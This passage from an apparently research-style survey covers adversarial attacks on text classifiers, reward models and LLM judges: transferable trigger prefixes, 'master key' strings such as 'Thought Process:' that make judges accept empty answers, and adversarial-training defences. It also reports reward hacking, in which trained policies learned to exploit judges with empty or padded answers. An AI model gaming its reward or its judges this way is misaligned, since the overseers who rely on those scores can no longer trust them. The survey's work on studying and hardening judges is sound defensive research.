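The label-only attack succeeded more often than TextFooler, which uses scores. The difference reflects the two methods more than the value of a score, because an attacker who sees scores can also see when the label changes and could run the label-only attack too. TextFooler spends many of its queries on ranking words, while random replacement quickly produces a wrong label but alters more words. With 50 queries, older label-only methods changed 22% to 31% of the words in short reviews. The figures for changed words cover only successful attacks, so TextFooler's come from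 a smaller and probably easier set of reviews.

Some of these successful attacks may have changed the review's meaning. When ten volunteers labeled reviews that LBA had altered, they chose the original label 70% of the time for short reviews and 91% of the time for long ones. With the same caveat, 50 queries were also enough to flip the label that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to 72% of short reviews.

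None of these attacks adds a prefix, but the same approach should work with prefixes. The attacker would start with a prefix long enough to flip the label, then delete tokens as long as the label stays wrong, much as Liu and colleagues do in their last step.

### Building the attack on another model

An attacker who can't query the target, or wants to avoid notice, can use a surrogate, which is a model that does the same task and whose weights the attacker has. The surrogate may be a public model, a model trained on similar data, or a copy trained on the target's outputs. The attacker searches for a prefix on the surrogate and then uses it on the target.

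The danger is that the search exploits an accident of the surrogate's weights. With several surrogates f₁ to f_M, the attacker can look for the prefix p that minimises

the average of L(ỹ, f_m(p ⊕ x)) over texts x and surrogates m,

where L is again the loss for the label ỹ that the attacker wants. A prefix that fools only one of the surrogates leaves a high loss on the others, so the search favours prefixes that work on all of them.

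*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a reason why attacks made of real tokens can transfer between models. If one network turns a text into an internal vector h and scores it as w · h, and a second network rotates everything by Q, so that its internal vector is Qh and its weights are Qw, both give every text the same score. Any prefix that fools one therefore fools the other. An attack that adds a vector directly to h has the most effect when the vector points in the direction of w. Adding that same vector inside the second network has only cos θ times the effect, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the effect nearly vanishes. Tokens can still transfer because each model converts them to vectors using its own embedding table. Real models don't compute identical functions, however, so the argument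 shows only that prefixes can transfer.

### One-word triggers and reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues had an early success with this method, using one-word triggers for natural language inference. They averaged the gradients of two surrogate models to find the words, then tested them on a third model, built on ELMo, that had played no part in the search. Each of the five best words reduced the third model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 90.88% to about 1% or less. On average, these words reduced its accuracy slightly more than that of either surrogate. But all three models were trained on the same dataset, and the third differed from one surrogate only in its embeddings. The trigger words were mostly artefacts of that dataset, so any model trained on it would probably have been vulnerable.

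In reading comprehension, where artefacts explained less, transfer was weaker. Wallace and colleagues built triggers on one model, then on two copies of it trained from different random starting points, and tried them on three other models. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the planted answer, with the unseen models averaged:

| Question | Original model: one surrogate | Original model: two surrogates | Unseen models: one surrogate | Unseen models: two surrogates |
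|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48% | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| When | 44% | 39% | 23% | 23% |
| Where | 47% | 43% | 8% | 18% |

Adding the second surrogate made the triggers less effective on the original model and, for two of the three question types, more effective on other models. For "why" questions, both searches produced the same trigger. The test used only two surrogates of the same design, and surrogates with different designs might have helped more.

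Combining transfer with queries raised the success rate further. Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the triggers and checked the results on the ELMo-based model. Success rose from 50% to 73% on "why" questions and from 31% to 51% on "where" questions. Some of the tokens had therefore helped only on the surrogate.

### Models with the same embeddings

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the number of surrogates. Li, Liu and colleagues showed in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021) that three-word triggers transfer best between classifiers that use the same pre-trained embeddings. They trained three classifier designs on each of three sets of embeddings: FastText and GloVe, which give each word a fixed vector, and BERT, whose vectors depend on context. They found triggers using the LSTM classifiers and tested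 them on the others.

Each value in the table is a trigger's success rate on a target divided by the success rate of a trigger made for that target, so 1 means the two worked equally well.

| Embeddings of the surrogate | Reviews | Targets with the same embeddings | Targets with other embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | Yelp | 0.42–0.80 | 0–0.44 |
| GloVe | Yelp | 0.31–0.73 | 0–0.43 |
| BERT | Yelp | 0.67–0.70 | 0.02–0.37 |
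| FastText | Films | 0.93–1.00 | GloVe 0.70–1.00, BERT 0.02–0.12 |
| GloVe | Films | 0.96–1.00 | FastText 0.82–1.00, BERT 0.02–0.12 |
| BERT | Films | 1.16–1.56 | 0–0.10 |

On film reviews, triggers transferred well between FastText and GloVe, so shared embeddings helped but weren't always necessary. The ratios also don't show how hard the BERT-based classifiers were to fool. The 0.44 in the first row corresponds to a success rate of 6%, and the 1.56 in the last row to a success rate of roughly 25%. A ratio above 1 means the borrowed trigger did better than the one found on the target, so the search on the target missed a better trigger.

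Many current classifiers start from the same few public language models, so good surrogates should be easy to find. But the evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed during training, while developers today usually adjust the whole model.

### From a small judge to larger ones

Transfer is useful against a language-model judge because a student or a competitor may have no chance to test phrases on it. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) used FlanT5-xl, a public model with three billion parameters, as the surrogate. They built each phrase one word at a time, trying every word in an English word list and keeping the one that raised the average score most. The search used only 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies, and it worked better than greedy coordinate gradient.

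The attacks targeted absolute scoring, in which the judge grades one text, and pairwise comparison, in which it chooses the better of two. Adding four words to the end of a text raised FlanT5's average grade from 2.9–3.9 to 4.3–4.7 out of 5, and nearly every altered text then ranked first among its unaltered rivals. In pairwise comparison, the probability that the judge preferred the altered text rose only from 50% to 51–57%.

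Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can inflate a grade more easily than it can win a comparison, because for a grade it only has to push one text into a region that the model scores highly, while in a comparison it has to work against any other text. This seems plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

Raina and colleagues then tried the absolute-scoring phrases on 7B Llama 2 and Mistral models and on GPT-3.5. Phrases that inflated grades for a dialogue reply's continuity transferred very well to nearly all of them. Phrases aimed at overall quality transferred less well, and those for summaries had mixed success. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, perhaps because the later words fitted FlanT5 too closely. They didn't test whether the pairwise phrases transfer, so their advice to use comparisons rests only on results from the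 surrogate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models and found no family that was consistently robust, so the choice of judge offers no simple protection either.

### Uneven transfer between language models

Soor and colleagues' universal suffixes show how uneven transfer can be. They learned each suffix on Qwen2-1.5B and tried it on two other small language models. The table gives each model's accuracy without the suffix, followed by the points it lost when they added four tokens:

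| Task | Qwen2-1.5B (surrogate) | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91%, −17 | 71%, −29 | 45%, −2 |
| Paraphrase recognition | 77%, −28 | 73%, −45 | 73%, −41 |
| Inference | 83%, −6 | 57%, −14 | 57%, −9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 74%, −16 | 69%, −1 | 49%, −14 |
| Physical reasoning | 64%, −6 | 48%, −1 | 55%, −3 |

On paraphrases, the unseen models lost more accuracy than the surrogate. Phi-1.5 lost exactly as much with six or ten tokens as with four, so it was probably giving nearly every pair the same label. Some of the attack's failures mean little, because a model that already guesses has little accuracy to lose. The attack failed more clearly against Phi-1.5 on yes-or-no questions, where the model started at 69% accuracy. Four solved examples in the prompt removed the whole effect on paraphrases for Phi-1.5, but TinyLlama still lost 39 points. Soor and colleagues tested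 no model with more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

Transfer was also unreliable across the 13 larger open language models that Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

When many applications share one model, an attacker may not need a second model. Jev handles every task with the same weights, and only the developer's question changes. Liu and colleagues applied the suffix from each of their nine datasets to the other eight, which were paired with different questions. On average, a suffix flipped 18% of the documents in another dataset, and in 11 of the 72 pairings it flipped at least half. One suffix, found on full scientific papers, flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets. An attacker could therefore develop a suffix on a public application and use it on one they can't query, though for most pairs of tasks it would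 usually fail.

### Two products in 2019

Official records describe two cases in which researchers beat commercial classifiers without being given the model. One involved an antivirus product from Cylance that used a neural network to detect malicious programs. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports that researchers at Skylight Cyber worked out which features the network relied on and added certain harmless strings to the end of malicious files. The product then classified most of the files as safe. The strings didn't affect what the malware did, so this was a good word attack on programs instead of email. The researchers had first isolated properties of the model, so it wasn't a pure query attack.

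The researchers reported that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files they tested, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one component of the product in certain circumstances. Within days the company had made the parser detect tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published strings from working, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features.

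The other case combined both routes. Proofpoint's email filter wrote spam scores into message headers. An outsider could see these scores when a mail server later in the delivery chain returned a message sent to an address that didn't exist. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records that an attacker could collect the scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and use the copy to write emails that the real filter would score more favourably.

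Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low. The company pointed out that the copied score was an intermediate result that didn't directly block mail, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. It advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached other servers, and said they could also remove the score from the headers. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the problem, but neither record includes a count of the emails that got through or a report of any spammer using the method.

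## Reward models and language-model judges

Unlike Proofpoint, which exposed its filter's scores by accident, developers training a chatbot provide scores on purpose. A reward model or a language-model judge scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a few empty words raise an answer's score, the chatbot can learn to write them without anyone having planned an attack.

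### From a hidden vector to a score

A reward model is a language model with an added last layer, the value head, which turns the model's internal vector for a text into a single number. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, describe the usual training. People compare two answers to the same question, and training minimises

−log σ(S(c) − S(r)),

where S(c) is the score of the answer they chose, S(r) is the score of the one they rejected, and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. The model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers c is σ(S(c) − S(r)), so a lead of 2 means about 88%.

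Adding 10 to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so a reward model has no fixed threshold. In a comparison between two answers, the threshold for each is the other's score. If a prefix adds 2 to an answer's reward, that answer will win every comparison it was losing by less than 2.

A language-model judge needs no extra layer because it outputs its verdict as text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judges that produce scores, rankings and selections. In the simplest set-up for training, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a new answer, and replies "Yes" if the two answers match and "No" if they don't.

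Before each word, a language model calculates a value z for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's probability is proportional to e^z. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the judge's score as

F = z_No − z_Yes = (w_No − w_Yes) · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, the vector that the last layer produces where the reply begins, w_No and w_Yes are the weights for the two words, and b is a constant. F is the log-odds of "No" against "Yes", and its threshold is 0. At F = 3, "No" is 20 times as likely as "Yes", and an attacker has to lower F by more than 3.

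Once h is known, the score is a weighted sum, as in a linear spam filter. But an attacker can only choose the text, which affects h through dozens of nonlinear layers, so the weights don't yield a fixed list of good words. The formula also applies only to judges that begin with their verdict. Li and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on 1,000 correct answers, and every response began with "Yes" or "No".

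### Training as a search for high scores

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each question. The judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An attacker who can see scores does much the same by trying variants and keeping those that move the score. Training reinforces wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake as well as correct ones, because it uses only the scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score without getting better at the task.

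A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore defines a pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The paper's policy writes 256 answers per training step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the policy should learn it first.

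This prediction held in their experiments. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems in 36 runs with seven judges, and tracked 14 patterns such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern to increase sharply had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of a group of eight answers to the same problem from that answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets 0.5. A trick that fools the judge therefore gets the largest advantage on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

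The experiments don't show how often this happens by itself, because Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the policy beforehand. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy contained any of the patterns, and the three runs without planted patterns produced no exploitation.

Optimizing against a judge can also produce tricks that nobody planted. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program rewrote a model's instructions to improve its scores from a judge, and the model ended up wrapping every explanation in a boilerplate preamble full of the judge's favoured keywords. Such a preamble is close to a universal prefix of good words. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that a policy trained against a three-billion-parameter judge learned to pad its replies and repeat recent parts of the conversation. A reward based on length led to new tricks.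 All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in the training.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, didn't need a search because they tested every possible one-token answer to a question. They had ten public reward models score each token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. Testing every two-token answer would have taken 16 billion scores for each Llama model.

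The ten models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were among the top 20 on a public leaderboard. Their scores still differed a lot. One model scored "LOVE" highest, with the obscure word "sonder" close behind, and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

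To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues also had the reward models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. An attacker who tunes a text to one reward model therefore can't assume that another will score it highly too. The average correlation between a model and the website was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs in the same order. The visitors weren't a representative sample, so the models' error alone doesn't explain the lower figure.

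Most of the models also gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words tend to be common, which could explain the bias when the question asks for the greatest thing, so Christian and colleagues controlled for each word's emotional value. The bias remained in five of the ten models for that question, in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever, and in two when it asked for the best. People's preferences give no obvious reason to reward common words, so the researchers suspect that the bias comes from the language models the reward models were built on.

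They also used a version of greedy coordinate gradient to find longer answers. In the model whose top word was "LOVE", the word scored 4.6 alone and 9.0 between the asterisks that mark bold type. If the scores follow the formula above, a lead of 4.4 means a 99% chance that a person would prefer the version with asterisks. The comparison is rough because the published strings don't always show the exact tokens. This is one of the study's few results about adding tokens to an answer, since most of the others concern tokens that made up the whole answer.

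### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered their attack when a training run failed. They were training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the judge. During the run, the smaller model's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's answers correct.

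They then tested ten such strings, which they call "master keys", as complete answers to questions from five test sets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table gives false positive rates. A false positive here is an empty answer that the judge accepts, so a high rate means that the attack works. For a spam filter, by contrast, it is a legitimate message that gets blocked.

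| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst string and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

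Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Qwen2.5-RLVR are models trained specifically to check answers, and Master-RM is the repaired judge described below. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. When Lyu and colleagues tested the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B on 14 similar strings, it accepted essentially only one. Newer judges may therefore be much harder to fool, though one model is weak evidence.

The openers still work when reworded. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 54% of school arithmetic problems and "Let's do this step by step." for 50%. An instruction would also work when reworded, but these openers contain none. The judge seems to react to the kind of text rather than to particular tokens.

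Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the answer they were asked to grade. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder maths. It fell from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions but only from 62% to 50% on the other, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote of five attempts didn't reliably help. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's overall average false positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the seven-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%.

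To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test strings was in the new data. The resulting judge, Master-RM, agreed with human graders about as often as the best of the other judges.

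The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement over ordinary judges. Qwen2.5-RLVR, trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples, already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers lowered the average to 0.1%, but their main benefit was in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

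### Replacing an answer and adding to it

An adversarial prefix is added to the original text, while a master key replaces it. With a master key, the judge's input therefore contains no wrong answer that could count against the response. Li and colleagues measured how much this difference matters.

They first searched for strings that a policy might plausibly write. For each of 50 questions, they gave the judge the question and a heading for the solution, and collected likely continuations of one to seven tokens. They then submitted each continuation as the whole answer and kept those that changed the judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". The search uses no gradients, and its strings are far more natural than those from greedy coordinate gradient. The most natural string for each question had a perplexity of 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for greedy coordinate gradient.

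These strings, used as complete answers, produced false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four test sets. But Li and colleagues counted a question as a success if any string in a large pool worked on it. For Llama 3.3 70B on the MATH collection, the pool had 936 strings and the rate was 99.85%. The best single string worked on 33% of the questions, and the best ten together worked on 62%. Zhao and colleagues' ten strings worked on 68% of the same questions, so the new search did better there because it used more strings.

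For the second test, Li and colleagues kept a wrong answer, such as "Therefore, 12.", and added one string after it. The table shows the average over the four test sets for both set-ups, again counting a success if any string worked:

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
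| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 6% | 0% |
| Master-RM 7B | 6% | 0% |

Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. A judge that accepts an empty answer to almost any question can therefore still be hard to fool when it has a wrong answer to compare with the reference. Only the right-hand column gives much evidence about adversarial prefixes and suffixes.

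Even that column is hard to interpret as an attack success rate. Li and colleagues tested each wrong answer with hundreds of strings, so a single universal suffix would succeed less often. But they had selected the strings for their effect as complete answers, and a search for strings that work after a wrong answer might find more effective ones. They also tested only suffixes, and only after answers of a few words. A longer wrong solution could weaken the string's effect or give the judge more to misread.

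Other studies confirm that added text can raise scores when someone chooses it for that purpose. Raina and colleagues, for example, chose phrases that inflated a judge's grades. Kumar and colleagues tested prefixes on reward models without searching for effective ones. They trained a Llama 2 model on preferences from an online legal-advice forum and put "I am a woman." before one of two identical answers. The model scored the answer with the prefix higher 98.8% of the time. Because the answers were otherwise identical, even a tiny shift in score would decide the outcome, so this percentage doesn't measure how much the prefix changed the score.

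The prefix had less effect when the answers differed. Placed before the worse of two answers, it reduced the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%, so it reversed at least 23% of the comparisons that the model had got right. "I am a man." reduced accuracy by only four points. Both sentences leave the answer intact and don't change the quality of its advice, so they are prefix attacks, though weak ones. Optimised prefixes would presumably be stronger.

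Li and colleagues also tried strings found using a three-billion-parameter judge on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that grades answers from 1 to 5. They report that the share of bad answers graded 4 or higher rose from 38% to 81%. However, the 81% is an average over only the best strings of each length, and for most lengths the published table lists more successful strings than strings tested, which is impossible. These problems make the result weak evidence that the strings transfer.

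### What the geometry leaves open

Because F is linear in the hidden state h, Li and colleagues could examine how successful strings move h. In three judges, 40% to 60% of the variation in these shifts lay along a single direction, and the average shift pointed against w_No − w_Yes, the direction that favours "No". They say this describes strings that had already worked and doesn't establish why the verdict flipped.

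The formula justifies their caution. If a string changes the hidden state by Δh, it changes the score by (w_No − w_Yes) · Δh. A flip from "No" to "Yes" requires this product to be negative, so any collection of successful flips will on average point against w_No − w_Yes, whatever caused them. The cosine between the average shift and the decision direction was also small, between −0.08 and −0.18, so most of the average shift had no effect on the verdict. The shared main direction is more informative because it doesn't follow from the formula, but strings that resemble one another would also produce similar shifts.

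### Cleaning the input

Some of the strings imitate parts of the judge's prompt, such as the marker that opens a new speaker's turn or the heading above the reference answer. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained such a marker, a word like "answer", or a verdict. On strings found with other model families, Omni-Judge's false positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The plain word "Okay," made Qwen3-30B accept an answer for 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the test set.

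Removing strings from the attack isn't a defence an operator could use, since honest solutions also contain words like "answer". Li and colleagues therefore also tested a realistic filter, which deleted special markers and tidied the spacing before the answer reached the judge, Qwen3-30B. The judge's false positive rate was 96% without the filter and 97% with it. They expect such a filter to protect Omni-Judge but didn't test this. All these rates are for strings that replace the answer.

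### Hardening the judge

Li and colleagues also trained judges to reject the strings. They built 10,000 examples for each judge. Half were correct answers with casual lead-ins like "So we get", and the rest were strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside a plausible sentence. They trained each judge on strings found with models from its own family and tested it on strings found with models from other families.

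For Qwen3-30B, this reduced the false positive rate from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. Omni-Judge's rate rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%, because its training strings contained almost no imitations of the reference heading. When Li and colleagues sorted the same strings into nine types and trained on each type equally often, the rate fell to 10.0%.

Depending on the strings used, training can make a judge much worse. After training on ten strings spread across the types, Omni-Judge accepted 4% of the attacks. After training on the ten strings that had flipped the most verdicts, it accepted 98%, three times its rate before training. After training on fifty strings spread across the types, it accepted 99.9%, because most of the additional strings came from two types. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance,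 but it is too large for an operator to ignore.

The best result was also weaker against new strings. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two undefended models with a different random seed and kept the 3,954 strings that were new. These fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on about 10% of questions, up from 0.4%, and the better version of Omni-Judge on 12%. When they searched directly on the hardened judges, they found nothing in 807 attempts on Qwen3-30B and 50 on Omni-Judge, though 50 attempts are too few to show much.

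### Ten training runs with each judge

To test whether hardening helps during training, Li and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge and against the hardened one. For each judge, they did ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Each run produced 8,000 answers.

| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
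|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with at least 200 accepted | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The medians are the fairer comparison, since a single GSM8K run with the ordinary judge accounted for 5,629 of the accepted wrong answers. Hardening reduced the median by about 80% on both collections, but in two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words.

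The policy rarely used the kinds of strings that the search had found. Of the 13,190 wrong answers that the ordinary judge accepted, 88% were empty, and fewer than 2% clearly imitated the opening of a chatbot's prompt or reply. The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty answers, so training on the strings had also taught it to reject this simpler trick. In all these cases the policy had replaced its answer, so the runs provide little evidence about added text.

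A larger policy hacked the ordinary judge less. In three MATH runs with a seven-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers per run, too few to count as a collapse.

Results with other judges show that tests on a fixed list of strings poorly predict what happens in training. General-Verifier looked like the safest judge in Li and colleagues' tests, with false positive rates below 4%, yet all five training runs with it collapsed. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, General-Verifier generated one in its reasoning and then approved it. Zhao and colleagues had already found that it accepts a blank space for 67% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues report a rate of zero for the same ten strings. The two studies may have read its verdicts differently, because it normally writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

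Omni-Judge showed the opposite pattern. Some string from the pool fooled it on at least 96% of the questions in three of the four test sets, but training against it without hardening didn't collapse. Omni-Judge rejected empty answers, and the small policy never happened to write the strings that fooled it. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, exposure was close to zero despite the high false positive rate.

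## Training classifiers to resist

Li and colleagues made their judges harder to fool by training them on strings that had fooled other judges, much as Lowd and Meek had repaired their spam filters twenty years earlier. Both teams used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It works well against attacks that resemble the training examples. It is less clear how well it protects against other attacks and what drawbacks it has.

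### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the smallest average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each text with the largest loss an attacker could cause. For prefixes, it minimises

the average of max L(y, f_θ(p ⊕ x)) over training texts x with correct labels y,

where "max" stands for the loss under the most damaging prefix p of at most k tokens. Suppose one set of weights gives a review a loss of 0.05, which the worst prefix raises to 4, while another set gives it a loss of 0.2, which the worst prefix raises to 0.6. The first set is better by the ordinary standard and the second by the adversarial one.

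The trainer alternates between two steps. The trainer first searches for a damaging change to each text while keeping the weights fixed, then keeps those changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered texts. The new weights have new weak points, so the search has to start again.

No search can try all 125 trillion three-token prefixes. A search rarely finds the prefix that raises the classifier's loss most, and training lowers the loss only on the prefixes it does find. A classifier trained with a poor search may therefore still fail against a better one. He and colleagues found this when, to save computation, they searched on a copy of a Pythia classifier with some of its neurons removed. Greedy coordinate gradient later succeeded on 26% of reviews when the search had used the full model, 33% when the copy lacked the least important quarter of its neurons, and 89%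 when it lacked half. When the copy lacked a quarter of its neurons chosen at random, the attack succeeded on 95%.

The trainer must also decide in advance which changes to defend against. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) consider this limit more fundamental than the cost, because nobody can list every change that leaves a text's correct label intact.

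### Cheaper substitutes for the search

The most direct approach is to run a token search on every training text, which is slow. A faster version uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose a single swap per text. A trainer can also insert an unrelated sentence, which requires no search.

Another approach adds a small vector to each token's embedding instead of searching for real tokens. It uses the gradient to find the vector, up to a length ε, that raises the loss most. Because embeddings vary continuously, a few gradient steps are enough. Latent adversarial training does the same to the vectors in one of the model's middle layers.

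These shifts usually don't correspond to any text, so only an experiment can show whether the resulting classifier resists actual words. He and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews and attacked the results with ten-token suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Classifier | No defence | Trained on attacked tokens | Trained on shifted embeddings | Trained on shifted middle layers |
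|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% |

Training with shifted middle layers gave the best protection against token attacks, even though it used no attacked text. Training on attacked tokens took 5 to 22 times as much computation per step. He and colleagues note that training on attacked tokens might have done as well if given more rounds, so the table mainly shows what each method achieves with limited computation.

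A lighter defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small correction to its internal vectors. Correcting only the last token left 61% of the attacks successful, while correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. When only the last token is corrected, it can still attend to the other attacked tokens in the next layer, so they still affect the score.

### Does a larger model help by itself?

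Howe and colleagues carried out the broadest study of how model size and computation affect attacks on text classifiers. They trained Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The six tasks were to detect spam, judge film reviews, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and decide which of two words is longer. In the last two tasks, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything that follows, so a suffix can't change the correct answer.

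The attacks included random tokens and greedy coordinate gradient, both with ten-token suffixes, and BEAST, which builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time without gradients. A small language model proposes the next tokens, and BEAST keeps the seven partial suffixes that work best on the target.

Before any adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. The largest Pythia models were much harder to fool on film reviews. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Accuracy can't explain the spam results, because the smallest Pythia model already classified 98% of unaltered messages correctly and the largest 99%.

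Reward models don't become steadily more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three sizes of one strong public family. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted token swaps better than the 1-billion and 8-billion models. Adding an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good answer 0.5% of the time in the smallest model and 2.0% of the time in the largest.

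Results for images look more encouraging, but they can't be fairly compared with the results for text. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. That figure averages over random noise, geometric masks, pasted objects and unusual renderings of familiar things, which are far milder than a search for inputs that fool one particular model.

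Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied search models in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. They found that resistance to attack varied erratically with size in ordinary models but followed a smooth curve after adversarial training. Their models had at most 87 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it agrees with what Howe and colleagues found next.

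### Rounds of attack and training

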